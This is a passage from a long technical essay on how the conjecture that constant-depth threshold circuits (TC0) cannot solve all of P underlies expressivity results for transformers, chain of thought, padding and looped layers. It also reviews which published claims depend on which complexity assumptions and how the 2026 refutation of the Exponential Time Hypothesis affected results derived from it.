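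After the refutations, Gasarch suggested weaker conjectures, such as that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, or that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. The conjecture about TC0 leaves even more room for surprises. An algorithm that evaluates any circuit in depth (log n)², or even in depth log n, would not refute it, though either would be far more surprising than the new exponent for 3SUM.

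None of the refuted beliefs is known to imply the conjecture, either. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so its failure removed a reason to believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, which raises the odds of P = NP by a factor of about 1.7. The effect on the conjecture should be smaller, since the refutations weaken only our general trust in experts' sense of what is hard.

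Of the wrong expert predictions, the one about unitary synthesis should worry believers in the conjecture most. The question was whether something is possible in polynomial time at all, and Aaronson wrote that the answer was "the opposite of what most of us expected". The solution also resembles a non-uniform circuit family, because for every quantum operation an oracle exists that makes it easy, but the proof gives no efficient way to construct that oracle. Experts had underestimated what arbitrary, hard-to-find information can do, and the non-uniform conjecture says that such information is not enough to put P in TC0. The analogy is loose, since the oracle may store exponentially many bits and a TC0 circuit only polynomially many, but it is a reason to trust the uniform version of the conjecture more than the non-uniform one.

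The lack of a refutation from OpenAI's October effort is also weak evidence for the conjecture. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that OpenAI's model had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, and that none of the solutions brought P versus NP any closer. None of them refuted the conjecture. Suppose someone had put the chance that the conjecture is false at 5 per cent, and the model was asked about it and had a one-in-ten chance of finding the threshold circuits if they exist. Its failure to find them should then lower that 5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

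## How does the conjecture enter proofs about transformers?

Constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass, the computation that turns an input text into one new token. A transformer that solved a P-complete problem in a single forward pass, at every input length, would therefore give such circuits for every problem in P. If the conjecture is true, no such transformer exists.

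A transformer can get past this limit by generating many tokens and reading them back. In a standard mathematical model of transformers, the uniform version of the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that doing this lets a transformer solve problems it could not solve with blank extra tokens.

### What happens in a forward pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a transformer's computation step by step. The model first turns each of the n input tokens into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. A fixed number of layers then update all n vectors. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute its output, which may be the next token or a yes-or-no answer.

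Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Position i computes a score for every position j from the two positions' vectors. Softmax attention, the usual kind, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position i then receives the weighted average of the information from all positions. Finally, a feed-forward network, a small network with fixed weights, updates each vector separately.

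Complexity theory requires a model that accepts inputs of every length. The usual choice is a log-precision transformer, whose layers stay the same as the input length n grows, while its numbers have O(log n) bits. With fewer bits, the model might not be able to distinguish all the positions, since numbering a million positions takes 20 bits.

### Why threshold circuits can simulate it

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) builds its circuit from lookup tables and addition. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so its lookup table can have one AND gate for each input and one OR gate for each output bit. Each OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that make its bit 1. Including NOT gates, the table has depth 3. The table for a function of 20 bits has about a million AND gates.

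In their model, a position's whole vector has only O(log n) bits. Lookup tables can therefore compute the score for any pair of positions, divide a score by the total and apply the feed-forward network, all without threshold gates.

Adding up n numbers requires threshold gates. A lookup table would be far too large, because the numbers together have about n log n bits. But their total is at most a polynomial in n, so a circuit can have one threshold gate for each possible total t, which outputs 1 when the sum is at least t. The bits of each number enter the gate with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. For the numbers 3 and 2, the gates for 1 to 5 output 1 and the gate for 6 outputs 0. An AND gate can then detect that the sum is 5, and OR gates can write it in binary. A thousand numbers below 1,000 need fewer than a million threshold gates. This construction works for whole numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal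 use an approximate version for floating-point numbers, which consist of some leading digits and an exponent.

The circuit for one layer works as follows, where a is the depth of an addition circuit:

1. Compute the scores for all pairs of positions at once, in depth 3.
2. For each position, add up its scores, in depth a.
3. Divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the other position's vector, in depth 3.
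4. Add up the products, in depth a.
5. Apply the feed-forward network at every position, in depth 3.

Each layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a, and looking up the initial vectors adds 3. If a is 5, an 80-layer model becomes a circuit of depth 3 + 80 × 19 = 1,523. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

### Precision, attention and uniformity

A lookup table for a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each would have 2^65,536 rows. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) instead uses the TC0 circuits for arithmetic mentioned earlier. These also allow much higher precision, because they work even when the numbers have polynomially many bits.

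Softmax also needs exponentials. To compute e^x, the circuit subtracts a multiple of log 2 (about 0.693) from x so that only a small remainder r is left. It then uses the series

e^r = 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + ...

For x = 5, subtracting 7 × log 2 leaves r ≈ 0.148. The first four terms add up to about 1.1595, and multiplying by 2⁷ gives 148.41, which agrees with e⁵ to two decimal places. The number of terms needed is proportional to the bits of precision, and the circuit can compute all the terms at once. A similar series gives square roots, which transformers need for layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector.

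Floating-point sums take more care, because an exact sum of numbers with very different exponents could have exponentially many digits. Chiang groups numbers of similar size and adds each group exactly. The group with the largest sum then determines the rounded result, except that the direction of rounding may depend on the sign of the next group's sum.

With these circuits, Chiang proved that softmax transformers stay in uniform TC0 even if their numbers have polynomially many bits. The same holds for transformers with averaging-hard attention, which gives equal weight to all positions that share the highest score and none to the others. If such a model has rational weights and no layer normalisation, its arithmetic can be exact. Its numbers are then fractions that become at most about n times as long with each layer, so their length is still polynomial in n after a fixed number of layers.

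The way a computer rounds its sums also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, assume that it adds all n numbers before rounding. Real hardware may round after every addition, and then the order of the additions can affect the result. With two significant digits, adding 0.4 to 10 gives 10, and adding another 0.4 gives 10 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 10 then gives 10.8, which rounds to 11.

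Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved the TC0 bound for transformers that round at every step and use fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. They left open whether the bound also holds when these transformers use log-precision floating-point numbers. If the precision stays constant as n grows, the model is in the smaller class AC0.

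The bounds also became more uniform. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), an early bound covered averaging-hard attention, and later work tightened it by showing that a program with logarithmic memory can generate the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for softmax attention, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proved the stricter condition that an algorithm can answer questions about any single gate in logarithmic time.

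A proof about transformers that use the same weights at every input length needs only the uniform conjecture, because a simple program can generate the matching circuits. If the weights may change arbitrarily with the length, the circuits are non-uniform and the proof needs the stronger, non-uniform conjecture.

### The argument in three lines

The standard proof that a transformer cannot solve some task in one forward pass is short:

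1. Everything the model can compute in one forward pass is in TC0.
2. The task is P-complete.
3. So if TC0 does not contain P, the model does not solve the task at all input lengths.

For the circuit value problem, the model might receive the earlier three-gate example as the text "g1 = x1 AND x2, g2 = NOT g1, g3 = g2 OR x3, with x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0", and it has to answer 0 or 1. If a log-precision transformer with 80 layers answered correctly for every circuit of every size, the simulation would give threshold circuits of some fixed depth that solve the circuit value problem. Since every problem in P reduces to this one, TC0 would contain P.

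If the conjecture is true, every such transformer gives a wrong answer for some circuit, whatever its weights are. It must make mistakes at infinitely many input lengths, because a threshold circuit could store the correct answers for any finite number of lengths. But the proof does not identify the circuits that the model gets wrong, and there may be only one at each of those lengths.

The abstract of *The Parallelism Tradeoff* states its main example under the assumption that L and P differ. The proof needs only the weaker assumption, given in a footnote, that uniform TC0 and P differ. For a task that is complete for a smaller class, the same three-line argument needs a stronger assumption. The S5 word problem, for example, is complete for NC1, so the third line becomes "if TC0 and NC1 differ".

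Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer can correctly evaluate a threshold circuit of constant depth given as part of its input. If the conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for circuits whose depth grows with their size.

The argument covers only a model that answers immediately. Its first line fails if the model may generate tokens and use them as input.

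### Generating tokens and reading them back

A chain of thought consists of tokens that the model generates before its answer. The model runs another forward pass to produce each token, using the input and all the tokens so far. A chain of 1,000 tokens therefore allows about 1,000 times as many serial steps as a single pass, and the chain can be longer for longer inputs.

With such a chain, even a small transformer can solve the circuit value problem one gate at a time. For the circuit above, it would write 1 for g1, 0 for g2 and 0 for g3. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's two input values and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. This output becomes the next token, which later steps can read.

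Li and colleagues use this method to simulate any family of polynomial-size circuits. They store the circuit in the vectors that encode positions. The vector for position 500, for example, contains the type of the next gate and the indices of its inputs. The model can therefore be completely different for each input length. With polynomially many generated tokens, such models solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems that have polynomial-size circuits of any depth. Each number in the model needs only a constant number of bits if the vectors have about log n entries.

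Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use one model for all lengths. It simulates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each generated token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. The model never writes out the tape itself, so it has to work out which symbol is in the current cell:

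1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's position.
2. It looks for the latest earlier step at which the machine was in the same position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote in that step.

Suppose the machine starts on cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now back on cell 1, where it wrote a symbol in its second step.

Attention complicates the first of these tasks because it computes averages instead of sums. If three moves add up to 1, it gives 1/3, and after 300 moves it would divide the sum by 300. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. The model stores a position x as the direction of the vector (x, 1), which doesn't change when both entries are divided by the same number. To compare two positions, the model takes the dot product of their normalised vectors, which is exactly 1 if the positions are equal and less otherwise. For positions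 3 and 4 the result is about 0.997. For 1,000 and 1,001 it is below 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the construction needs hard attention, which selects the highest score however close the others are.

These transformers need only one token to simulate each step of a computation, so a chain of thought of polynomial length can carry out any polynomial-time computation. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. These transformers therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

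Li and colleagues show that fixed-point transformers that generate only O(log n) tokens stay in TC0, because a circuit can try all possible chains at once. If the model generates ten tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are 1,024 chains. For each chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have generated at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. With c log n such tokens, there are n^c chains, which is still polynomial in n.

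The model can solve the S5 word problem for n permutations with about n tokens, by writing down the product so far after each permutation. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it cannot solve this problem in a single pass.

### Blank tokens

Padding tokens are blank tokens added to the input. They give the model more positions at which to compute, but the model processes them all in the same forward pass, so it gets no additional serial steps. Polynomially many padding tokens make the input only polynomially longer, so TC0 circuits can still simulate the model.

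Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with enough padding, transformers can also solve every problem in uniform TC0. Their proof uses the fact that first-order formulas with a "for most" quantifier define exactly these problems. On an input of length n, a formula with k variables needs about n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning input positions to the variables.

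Consider the formula "for most positions i, there is a later position j with the same symbol", and the input ababa. The formula has two variables and the input has five symbols, so the model uses 25 padding tokens, one for each pair (i, j):

1. Each padding token looks up the symbols at i and j, and records 1 if they are the same and j comes after i. Otherwise it records 0.
2. Each padding token averages these records over all tokens with the same i. The averages are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 0 and 0 for the five values of i. An average above 0 means that a suitable j exists.
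3. The model averages over i. A suitable j exists for three of the five positions, which is more than half, so the formula is true.

Each quantifier ("for all", "for most" or "there is") takes one averaging step, so the number of layers depends on the formula and not on the length of the input.

The model in this theorem uses averaging-hard attention. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extended the result to softmax attention and to vectors of any length up to a polynomial in n. The precision has to grow with n, but once it is logarithmic, increasing it further adds no expressive power. They allow a different softmax model for each input length, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can construct it. For softmax to pick out a single position, the gap between attention scores must grow with n. It remains open whether a softmax model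 with one fixed set of weights can do everything a hard-attention model can.

### When chain of thought adds power

Transformers with polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, and transformers with a polynomial chain of thought solve exactly the problems in P. So proving that transformers can solve some problem with a chain of thought but not with padding is equivalent to proving the uniform conjecture, that P is not contained in uniform TC0.

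The equivalence assumes a fixed number of layers, the same weights at all input lengths, O(log n) bits of precision and averaging-hard attention. The model must also be able to apply layer normalisation to a selected part of a vector, which standard transformers do not do. The construction for the chain-of-thought theorem needs attention restricted to earlier positions, while the one for the padding theorem also lets each position attend to itself. Both theorems hold for a model that may use either kind of attention.

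The results of Li and colleagues give a similar equivalence for the non-uniform conjecture. Their models have log precision, may differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next, and may use vectors with polynomially many entries. Without generated tokens, these models solve exactly the problems in non-uniform TC0, and with polynomially many generated tokens they solve exactly those in P/poly. As explained earlier, if TC0 contains P, constant-depth threshold circuits can replace all polynomial-size circuits, so TC0 equals P/poly. Chain of thought therefore adds power to these models if and only if the non-uniform conjecture is true.

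| Model | Without generated tokens | With polynomially many | Does chain of thought add power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights at all lengths, log precision, polynomial padding allowed | Uniform TC0 | P | Exactly if the uniform conjecture is true |
| Different model for each length, log precision, polynomially long vectors | TC0 | P/poly | Exactly if the conjecture is true |
| Different model for each length, constant precision, polynomially long vectors | AC0 | P/poly | Yes, because of parity |

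Comparing a single forward pass with a polynomial chain of thought does not require the conjecture if the model has neither padding nor long vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper shows that a Turing machine can carry out one forward pass of a log-precision transformer in about n² steps, ignoring powers of log n. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in P need about n³ steps, so a polynomial chain of thought can solve them but a single forward pass cannot.

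The model fails at these problems because it cannot do enough work, however the work is arranged. Padding removes this limit by adding positions, so only a comparison with padded models isolates the contribution of serial steps. The time bound also does not rule out solving the circuit value problem, for which about n² steps are enough.

For the same reason, an unpadded transformer might be unable to solve the circuit value problem even if the conjecture is false. Threshold circuits for the problem might exist but have size n^100, which is too large for a forward pass without padding. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without padding cannot solve every problem in TC0, unless circuits of some fixed polynomial size are enough for all of TC0. The conjecture that TC0 does not contain P is therefore sufficient for the three-line argument, but it is known to be necessary for the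 conclusion only when the transformer is padded.

### Repeating layers

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers, and can repeat it more times for longer inputs. This adds serial steps without generating tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that, for an input of length n, about log n repetitions are enough to recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass from left to right. The S5 word problem is a regular language.

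A model saves steps by combining results in pairs. To multiply 1,024 permutations, it can multiply neighbouring pairs in the first round, leaving 512 products, then 256 after the second, and so on until one remains after ten rounds. An ordinary transformer with enough layers can do the same for inputs up to some maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000.

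Under the usual assumptions, looping a transformer's layers about log n times makes it more powerful than generating about log n tokens does. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits to the next step, while a loop passes on the vectors at all n positions. A circuit can try every possible chain of O(log n) tokens, but n vectors have far too many possible values to try.

Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on padding shows that padded transformers that loop their layers about (log n)^d times, for a fixed d of at least 1, can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC^d. This class is like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow like (log n)^d.

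| What the model may do | Problems it solves |
|---|---|
| Use polynomial padding | Uniform TC0 |
| Use polynomial padding and repeat layers about log n times | Uniform TC1 |
| Use polynomial padding and repeat layers about (log n)^d times, for any fixed d | Uniform NC |
| Generate polynomially many tokens | P |

Chain of thought can therefore do more than padding and loops of this length if and only if uniform NC and P differ. Assuming that they differ is stronger than assuming the uniform conjecture, because NC contains TC0, but the long failure to find parallel algorithms for P-complete problems supports it too.

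*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that transformers with polynomially many loops can carry out polynomial-time computations, and that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations. So a model can solve P-complete problems without writing anything down if it can take enough serial steps in some other way. If the uniform conjecture is false, padding alone is enough, because all four rows of the table then describe the same class.

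## Which AI claims depend on it, and what does the condition cost?

The theorem that threshold circuits can simulate a forward pass requires no unproved assumption. A paper needs one only when it claims that such circuits cannot solve a particular task. The conjecture is enough if the task is P-complete, but an easier task requires a stronger assumption. Many of the best-known claims concern easier tasks, so they could be false even if the conjecture is true.

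### Which assumption each claim needs

State tracking means following a situation through a series of changes. In the S5 word problem, the situation is the order of five objects, and each change rearranges them. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate Mamba and similar networks, which process a text by updating a state of fixed size. If TC0 and NC1 differ, these networks cannot solve the S5 word problem at every length, and neither can a transformer in one forward pass. Under the same condition, neither kind of network can follow every long program, because a program can rearrange the values of five variables.

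*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same assumption, that TC0 and NC1 differ, for its results on evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations, both modulo a prime. It also considers whether a grammar can generate a given string. This problem is P-complete if the grammar is part of the input and may contain rules that produce the empty string, so the conjecture is enough. If the grammar is fixed in advance, circuits of depth about (log n)² can solve the problem, and the usual assumption is again that TC0 and NC1 differ.

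Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network's links lead from one point to another, lies between NC1 and P. If the links work in both directions, the problem is complete for L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. If they work in only one direction, it is complete for NL, which is like L except that the program may guess. L contains NC1, and NL contains L, so assuming that TC0 does not contain L is safer than assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, and assuming that TC0 does not contain NL is safer still.

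Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, use the conjecture that many computers with small memories, exchanging messages in rounds, need about log n rounds to distinguish one ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points. Such computers can simulate transformers whose vectors are not too long, so if the conjecture is true, these transformers need about log n layers for the same task. The version of the conjecture that allows any polynomial number of computers implies that NC1 does not contain L, which in turn implies that P is not contained in TC0.

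The table also includes three claims that the following pages explain. They come from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (Lyu, Liu and Yan, 2026), and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025).

| What a model of fixed depth cannot do in one pass | Assumption in the paper | What would be enough |
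|---|---|---|
| Compose permutations (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal) | TC0 ≠ NC1 | The same |
| Evaluate arithmetic expressions (Feng and colleagues) | TC0 ≠ NC1 | The same |
| Find the end of a chain (Ran-Milo and colleagues) | TC0 ≠ NC1 | TC0 does not contain L |
| Represent rotations in space (Lyu and colleagues) | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Unclear, because the proof has a gap |
| Decide connectivity in a network with one-way links | TC0 does not contain NL | The same |
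| Check a string against a grammar in the input (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Uniform TC0 does not contain P | The same |
| Predict a cellular automaton (Liu and colleagues) | TC ≠ P | TC0 does not contain P |
| Distinguish one ring from two (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky) | About log n rounds of messages | TC0 does not contain L |

TC, in the second-to-last claim, is the same class as NC, so circuit depth may grow like a fixed power of log n.

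A proof of the conjecture would establish only the claims about grammars and cellular automata. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would establish every claim in the table except the one about rotations, though not the exact number of layers in the claim about rings. If the conjecture were false, all the assumptions about circuit classes would fail, because TC0 would contain all of P, including NC1, L and NL.

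### Following a chain to its end

Ran-Milo and colleagues give a transformer the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point. The transformer must output the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If the links are 5→2, 3→7, 2→6 and 7→1, and the starting point is 3, the answer is 1, because 3 leads to 7 and 7 leads to 1.

A model that is allowed to generate tokens before answering can write 7 and then 1. A model that has to answer immediately can narrow the answer to 1 or 6, the only points with no outgoing link, but it must then determine which of them is in the same chain as 3.

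To show that finding the ends of chains is hard, the researchers translate the S5 word problem into that task. Each stage of the shuffling becomes a column of five points, with links showing where each permutation moves each object. Following the links from the first column to the last reveals where an object ends up. Further steps turn these paths into two chains. A TC0 circuit that found the ends of chains could therefore solve the word problem, and TC0 would equal NC1.

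They could have assumed only that TC0 does not contain L, and their theorem would then hold even if TC0 equals NC1. Their translation goes through the problem of deciding which of two points comes first on a path, which Etessami proved complete for L in 1997. A TC0 circuit for chains would therefore put all of L in TC0.

The task also supports a stronger conclusion than most conditional results, because a model cannot fail on only a few rare inputs. Suppose a model of fixed depth output the right endpoint 60 per cent of the time on randomly numbered chains, whatever the distance to the end, where guessing between the two endpoints would give 50 per cent. For any pair of chains, a circuit could renumber the points at random many times, run the model on each version, translate the answers back and take the majority. For each length, some fixed list of renumberings gives the right answer on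 every input, and a non-uniform circuit can store that list. So if TC0 does not contain L, every model of fixed depth falls below 60 per cent at some distance, for infinitely many chain lengths.

In their abstract, Ran-Milo and colleagues write that the task "cannot be solved without Chain-of-Thought". The theorem itself is conditional, and it concerns a series of tasks of increasing length. A model with any fixed number of layers fails at some chain length, but the theorem does not give that length. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed for a similar task that each extra layer can double the distance a transformer looks ahead, so about 21 layers suffice for a million steps. Readers who see only the abstract could easily conclude that a current model cannot follow a chain of 50 links without writing it down.

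Most of the paper does not depend on the assumption. Ran-Milo and colleagues also prove that a single-layer transformer can solve the task by writing down one point after another. They show that, under some technical assumptions about training, rewarding only the final answer leads a model to this method if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. Both results would hold even if TC0 contained L, but one could then no longer explain the written steps by saying that no fixed-depth model can solve the task without them.

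### Rotations in space

Lyu and colleagues keep the condition in their abstract, but their proof has a different problem. They ask whether a vision transformer can turn images into vectors in a way that respects rotation. Rotating the object in the image should have the same effect on the vector as multiplying it by a matrix that depends only on the rotation:

E(g·I) = ρ(g)E(I)

Here I is the image, g the rotation, E the transformer and ρ(g) the matrix. The proof uses the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, onto itself. Deciding whether a long list of these rotations, applied in order, returns every face to its starting position is NC1-complete, as is the corresponding problem for permutations of five objects. The researchers argue that a transformer satisfying the equation must be able to solve the rotation problem.

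But the transformer receives an image of the object after all the rotations, not the list of rotations, so whoever produced the image has already multiplied them. However long the list was, the object is in one of at most 60 orientations, and the transformer only has to distinguish these. Using it to solve the word problem would require first computing the final image from the list, which is as hard as the word problem itself. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would therefore not establish the claim.

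Lyu and colleagues also write that if TC0 equalled NC1, a single forward pass could simulate "arbitrary loops of recursive reasoning". The equality would let it simulate computations of logarithmic depth, but simulating loops that run for any polynomial number of steps would require TC0 to contain P, which would make the conjecture false.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They call problems in TC parallel and all others inherently serial. Assuming that TC and P differ, they hypothesize that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

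A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once in each round, according to a fixed rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if the values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, read from left to right, are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. A single 1 surrounded by zeros grows to the left, giving 11, then 111, then 1101, then 11111. The problem is to find the value of one cell after n rounds.

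Liu and colleagues argue that this is serial by noting that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. That alone is not enough, because the automaton might take exponentially longer than the computer it simulates, and then we would learn little about problems in P from a fast way of predicting it. In 2006, Neary and Woods found a simulation that takes only polynomially longer, which makes the prediction problem P-complete.

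If the conjecture is true, no single transformer can predict Rule 110 in one forward pass for inputs of every length. This doesn't require the stronger assumption that TC and P differ. That assumption matters for models whose depth can grow with the input length n, because it implies that repeating layers (log n)² or (log n)³ times is not enough either. If TC equalled P, no problem in P would count as inherently serial, but a fixed number of layers might still be too few for Rule 110.

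In a summary box, Liu and colleagues call transformers and several other networks "provably incapable" of handling inherently serial problems in general, giving cellular automata as an example. Without the example, the statement is true by definition, because TC0 is part of TC and so a model limited to TC0 cannot solve a problem outside TC. The example makes the claim conditional, because nobody has proved that predicting the cellular automaton Rule 110 is outside TC, or even outside TC0. Proving that it is outside TC0 would prove the uniform conjecture.

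Dropping the condition also hides how much the four examples differ. The case for Rule 110 rests on a P-completeness theorem and an assumption that most complexity theorists accept. "Mathematical question answering" is not a precisely defined problem, and its hardness depends on which questions it includes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general even if a parallel method solves most practical cases or finds good enough approximations.

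Their own theorem is about diffusion models, which produce an image or text by removing noise over many steps. It shows that if the network that removes the noise is in TC0, the whole process stays in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. This upper bound on what the models can do holds without the conjecture, but the conclusion that diffusion models fail at Rule 110 depends on it.

Some claims also don't specify the type of circuit. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* that properly understanding a software project "cannot be handled by bounded-depth circuits". Such a statement is provable for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates if the task includes parity. For circuits with threshold gates, the kind that can simulate transformers, such a statement about a problem in P requires an unproved assumption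 if the circuits may have any polynomial size.

### What remains without the premise

A conditional theorem proves only an implication, but its contrapositive also holds. A proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a P-complete task in one pass at every input length would therefore refute the conjecture and settle a famous open problem. Decades of failed attempts to find parallel algorithms for these tasks are evidence that a researcher looking for such a transformer will fail.

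High test scores would not refute the conjecture, because a refutation requires a proof that covers every length. A model that predicts Rule 110 correctly on every example with up to 1,000 cells could still fail on longer rows.

The reductions behind the theorem now serve as evidence that the tasks are hard, but they would help solve those tasks if the conjecture were false. If someone found uniform threshold circuits for the circuit value problem, engineers could translate any polynomial-time task into that problem, and a transformer with enough blank tokens could solve it in one forward pass.

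### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a trusted premise that failed

This happened in October 2026 to a premise that researchers had used far more widely. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some c above 0. The strong version covers k-SAT, in which each clause may have up to k variables. It states that as k grows, the time needed gets arbitrarily close to that of trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

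According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October after generating 14 million tokens with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October, and Anthropic published its paper shortly afterwards. Both came with machine-checked proofs. Computational Complexity reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days. By the end of November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, which *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credited themselves with the main ideas.

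The new algorithms refuted a family of related hypotheses. They use no random numbers, so the version for randomised algorithms is false too. They count the satisfying assignments, which refutes the version for counting. The strong hypothesis is also false, because it implies the ordinary one.

The results that researchers had derived from these hypotheses did not all suffer the same fate:

| Result | Premise | Since October 2026 |
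|---|---|---|
| Finding k points that touch every link of a network takes time exponential in k | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| Finding the largest clique among n points takes time 2^Ω(n) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| Finding a clique of k points takes time about n^k, up to a constant factor in the exponent | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |
| Computing the edit distance of two texts takes about n² steps | Strong version | Lost its support |
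| Random numbers rarely speed up an algorithm by much | Randomised version | Still supported by a weaker premise |

A clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. The edit distance between two texts is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other.

Whether a result is false when its hypothesis fails depends on the direction of the reductions. To prove that edit distance is hard, researchers translated satisfiability into edit distance. A fast algorithm for edit distance would therefore give a fast one for satisfiability, but not the reverse. As Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity, the failure of the hypotheses doesn't mean that their implications are false.

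The first two results in the table also have reductions in the other direction. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that such reductions to 3-SAT now give subexponential algorithms for vertex cover, the problem of touching every link, and for independent set, which is the clique problem with links and gaps exchanged. A known shortcut first shrinks a vertex cover problem to at most 2k points, so the time is also subexponential in k.

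Other problems have reductions to 3-SAT that add too many variables for OpenAI's algorithm to help. If the chosen points must form a connected network, a natural translation needs about n log n variables instead of n. The algorithm divides its exponent by only about √(log n)/log log n, so the exponent would be roughly n√(log n) · log log n, which is larger than the exponent of n for trying every set of points. Fortnow gives two more examples in the same post on Computational Complexity. The best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time for the travelling salesman problem and roughly 2^(n/2) for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target.

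Reductions that once showed hardness, or just a connection between two problems, can now give faster algorithms. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) uses a translation of quantum circuits into the problem of counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas. An ordinary computer can now simulate some of these circuits in fewer steps, at least for very large inputs, but the algorithms are unlikely to be practical.

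Researchers have also begun to re-derive the lost bounds from other assumptions. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, assumes that no algorithm finds a clique of k points in time f(k) · n^c, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but c must not depend on k. Molter collects the old bounds that follow from this assumption and proves seven new ones. The refutation does not rule out this assumption. The title of *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) names a different replacement, SH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for proving bounds without any hypothesis, at least for restricted models of computation such as constant-depth circuits.

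The safest results came from looking for the weakest premise that would suffice. In 2023, *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, by Chen, Rothblum and colleagues, showed that the randomised hypothesis implies a way to remove randomness from algorithms with little slowdown, though only on average over inputs and at infinitely many input lengths. It also showed that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that it is hard to evaluate formulas in which "for all" and "there is" may alternate any number of times. The new algorithms do not solve this harder problem.

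The claim about chains can be protected in a similar way, by basing it on the premise that TC0 does not contain L rather than on TC0 ≠ NC1. It would then keep its support even if someone found constant-depth threshold circuits for the S5 word problem, which would disprove TC0 ≠ NC1.

### The case for using unproved assumptions

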